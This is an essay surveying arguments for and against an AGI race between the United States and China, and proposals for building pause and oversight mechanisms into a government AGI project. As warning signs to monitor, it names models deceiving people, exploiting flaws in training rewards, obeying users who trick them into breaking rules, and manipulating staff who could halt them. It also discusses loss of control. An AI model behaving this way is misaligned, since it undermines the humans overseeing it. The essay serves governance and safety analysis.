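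A country with a comfortable lead might dismiss the danger of war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly attacked the leader, but players risk nothing real by attacking. No great power has attacked another's nuclear programme in peacetime to stop it from getting the bomb. Their argument about war therefore looks weaker than their argument about losing control.

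The warning about concentrated power may not deter leaders either. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive, but the people who run a project might gain personally from controlling it. China's leaders also have no liberal democracy to protect.

American leaders do not currently sound trapped. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America will stay ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues also worry that early success in controlling AGI could make governments complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have made people treat deterrence as permanent. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction have no reason to race towards it or to stop companies approaching it step by step.

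Supporters of a race also have reasonable arguments. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction, supporters think that AGI is feasible soon and would bring a decisive advantage, that their country's safety depends on who gets it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They also argue that aligned AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and that alignment researchers may need advanced models to study and to help with the research.

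Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. The trust dilemma implies the same, since a country whose rival races gets 1 if it also races and 0 if it holds back. They answer that such certainty is implausible, and that a country's own behaviour affects whether its opponent races. They seem right about China at present. But a president who already believes that China is racing will need evidence about Chinese laboratories more than another argument about the dangers of AI.

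The physicist Max Tegmark rejects even this exception. In *The Hopium Wars* he responds to Amodei's proposal that democracies build powerful AI quickly, use it to gain military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperate. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because he expects people to build AGI before they know how to control it, so both sides would lose as soon as either finished.

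One reader of Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI is worse or more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. They guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25% and the chance of lasting authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50–75%. Someone with those estimates might sensibly prefer to race, but not someone with the opposite estimates.

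Tegmark suggests that each country, in its own interest, ban AI it cannot control, as it bans unsafe drugs, and develop controllable AI as fast as it likes. A government that thinks uncontrolled AGI would destroy it has no reason to wait for a treaty before stopping its own project. Tegmark thinks that once the United States and China had both adopted such bans, they could press other countries to follow. This would require less diplomacy than a treaty, but leaders would have to be convinced that nobody can yet control AGI.

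### Building in a way to stop

A project might begin under leaders who want to race and later find evidence that racing is too dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes rules that would help a centralised American project notice such evidence and act on it. She takes no position on whether the government should start such a project.

The project would have to measure how hard alignment is proving to be. It would be a bad sign if researchers could not stop models from deceiving people, exploiting flaws in their training rewards or obeying users who trick them into breaking rules, and a good sign if they found methods that fixed these problems and kept working as models grew. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people who wanted to continue would not also judge the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no well-established way to make such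 estimates.

Under one proposal, technical staff would report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Emergency reports would use a system modelled on CRITIC, which sends urgent intelligence to the American president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Staff who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to a panel anonymously through a representative, whereas dissenters on the Manhattan Project had no comparable process.

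Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run for up to an hour, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A designated colleague would carry out the halt, and would otherwise stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. If 500 employees each had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, and each alarm stopped training for an hour, the project would lose only about five hours a month. The one-hour limit would also restrict anyone who used safety as an excuse for sabotage.

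Before starting a large training run, using a new model internally or giving it more access, the project would need permission from a board of technical experts. The developers would have to show that the next step was safe, and a large majority of the board would have to agree. If a five-member board needed four votes, two members with doubts could stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects pauses to be necessary.

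Congress would have to give the board this power by law. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of Hastings-Woodhouse's models, can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject. Even a board with binding powers would depend on politicians, because the president would nominate its members and could choose people who shared his wish to race. She wants the board to consider only technical safety, but recognises that fear of a rival could affect how much risk its members accept.

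To make it easier to stop without falling behind China, she recommends that from the start of the project, a separate team, perhaps at a national laboratory, develop ways to verify an international halt. The team would not need access to the most secret work, so it could cooperate with foreign researchers. If the board then stopped the project, the president could offer China a way to verify a halt as well as a promise.

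### Deciding how the project ends

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government AGI project to plan from the beginning how it would use the advantage of building AGI first. That use should be non-violent, respect other countries' sovereignty and not provoke them to retaliate. She says this may prove impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy ahead of winning.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a national project would be unacceptably dangerous and that governments should prepare for a halt instead. If a government starts one anyway, the paper suggests that it work out exactly what strategic advantage it needs. It might get this advantage from AI that replaces ordinary workers or strengthens its defences, without automating AI research or building superintelligence. A narrower aim would also make it clear when the project was finished, whereas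 a race for general superiority might seem endless.

They also want the project to decide in advance which warning signs would make it change course, who would have the authority to decide, and how it would persuade foreign projects to stop as well. They mostly list these as research questions and do not answer them. They doubt that a racing project would even notice the hardest safety problems, because noticing and solving them both require moving slowly.

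People would also lose their positions if the project changed course. Barnett and Scher observe that those in power might have to give up that power for the project to turn into a halt. Founders could make this easier by promising researchers and managers jobs in verification or safety if the board ended the race, and by setting a date after which the project would lose its funding unless Congress voted to renew it. Opponents would then only need to block a renewal, which is easier than passing a law to cancel a project that its staff, its contractors and the president all want to keep.
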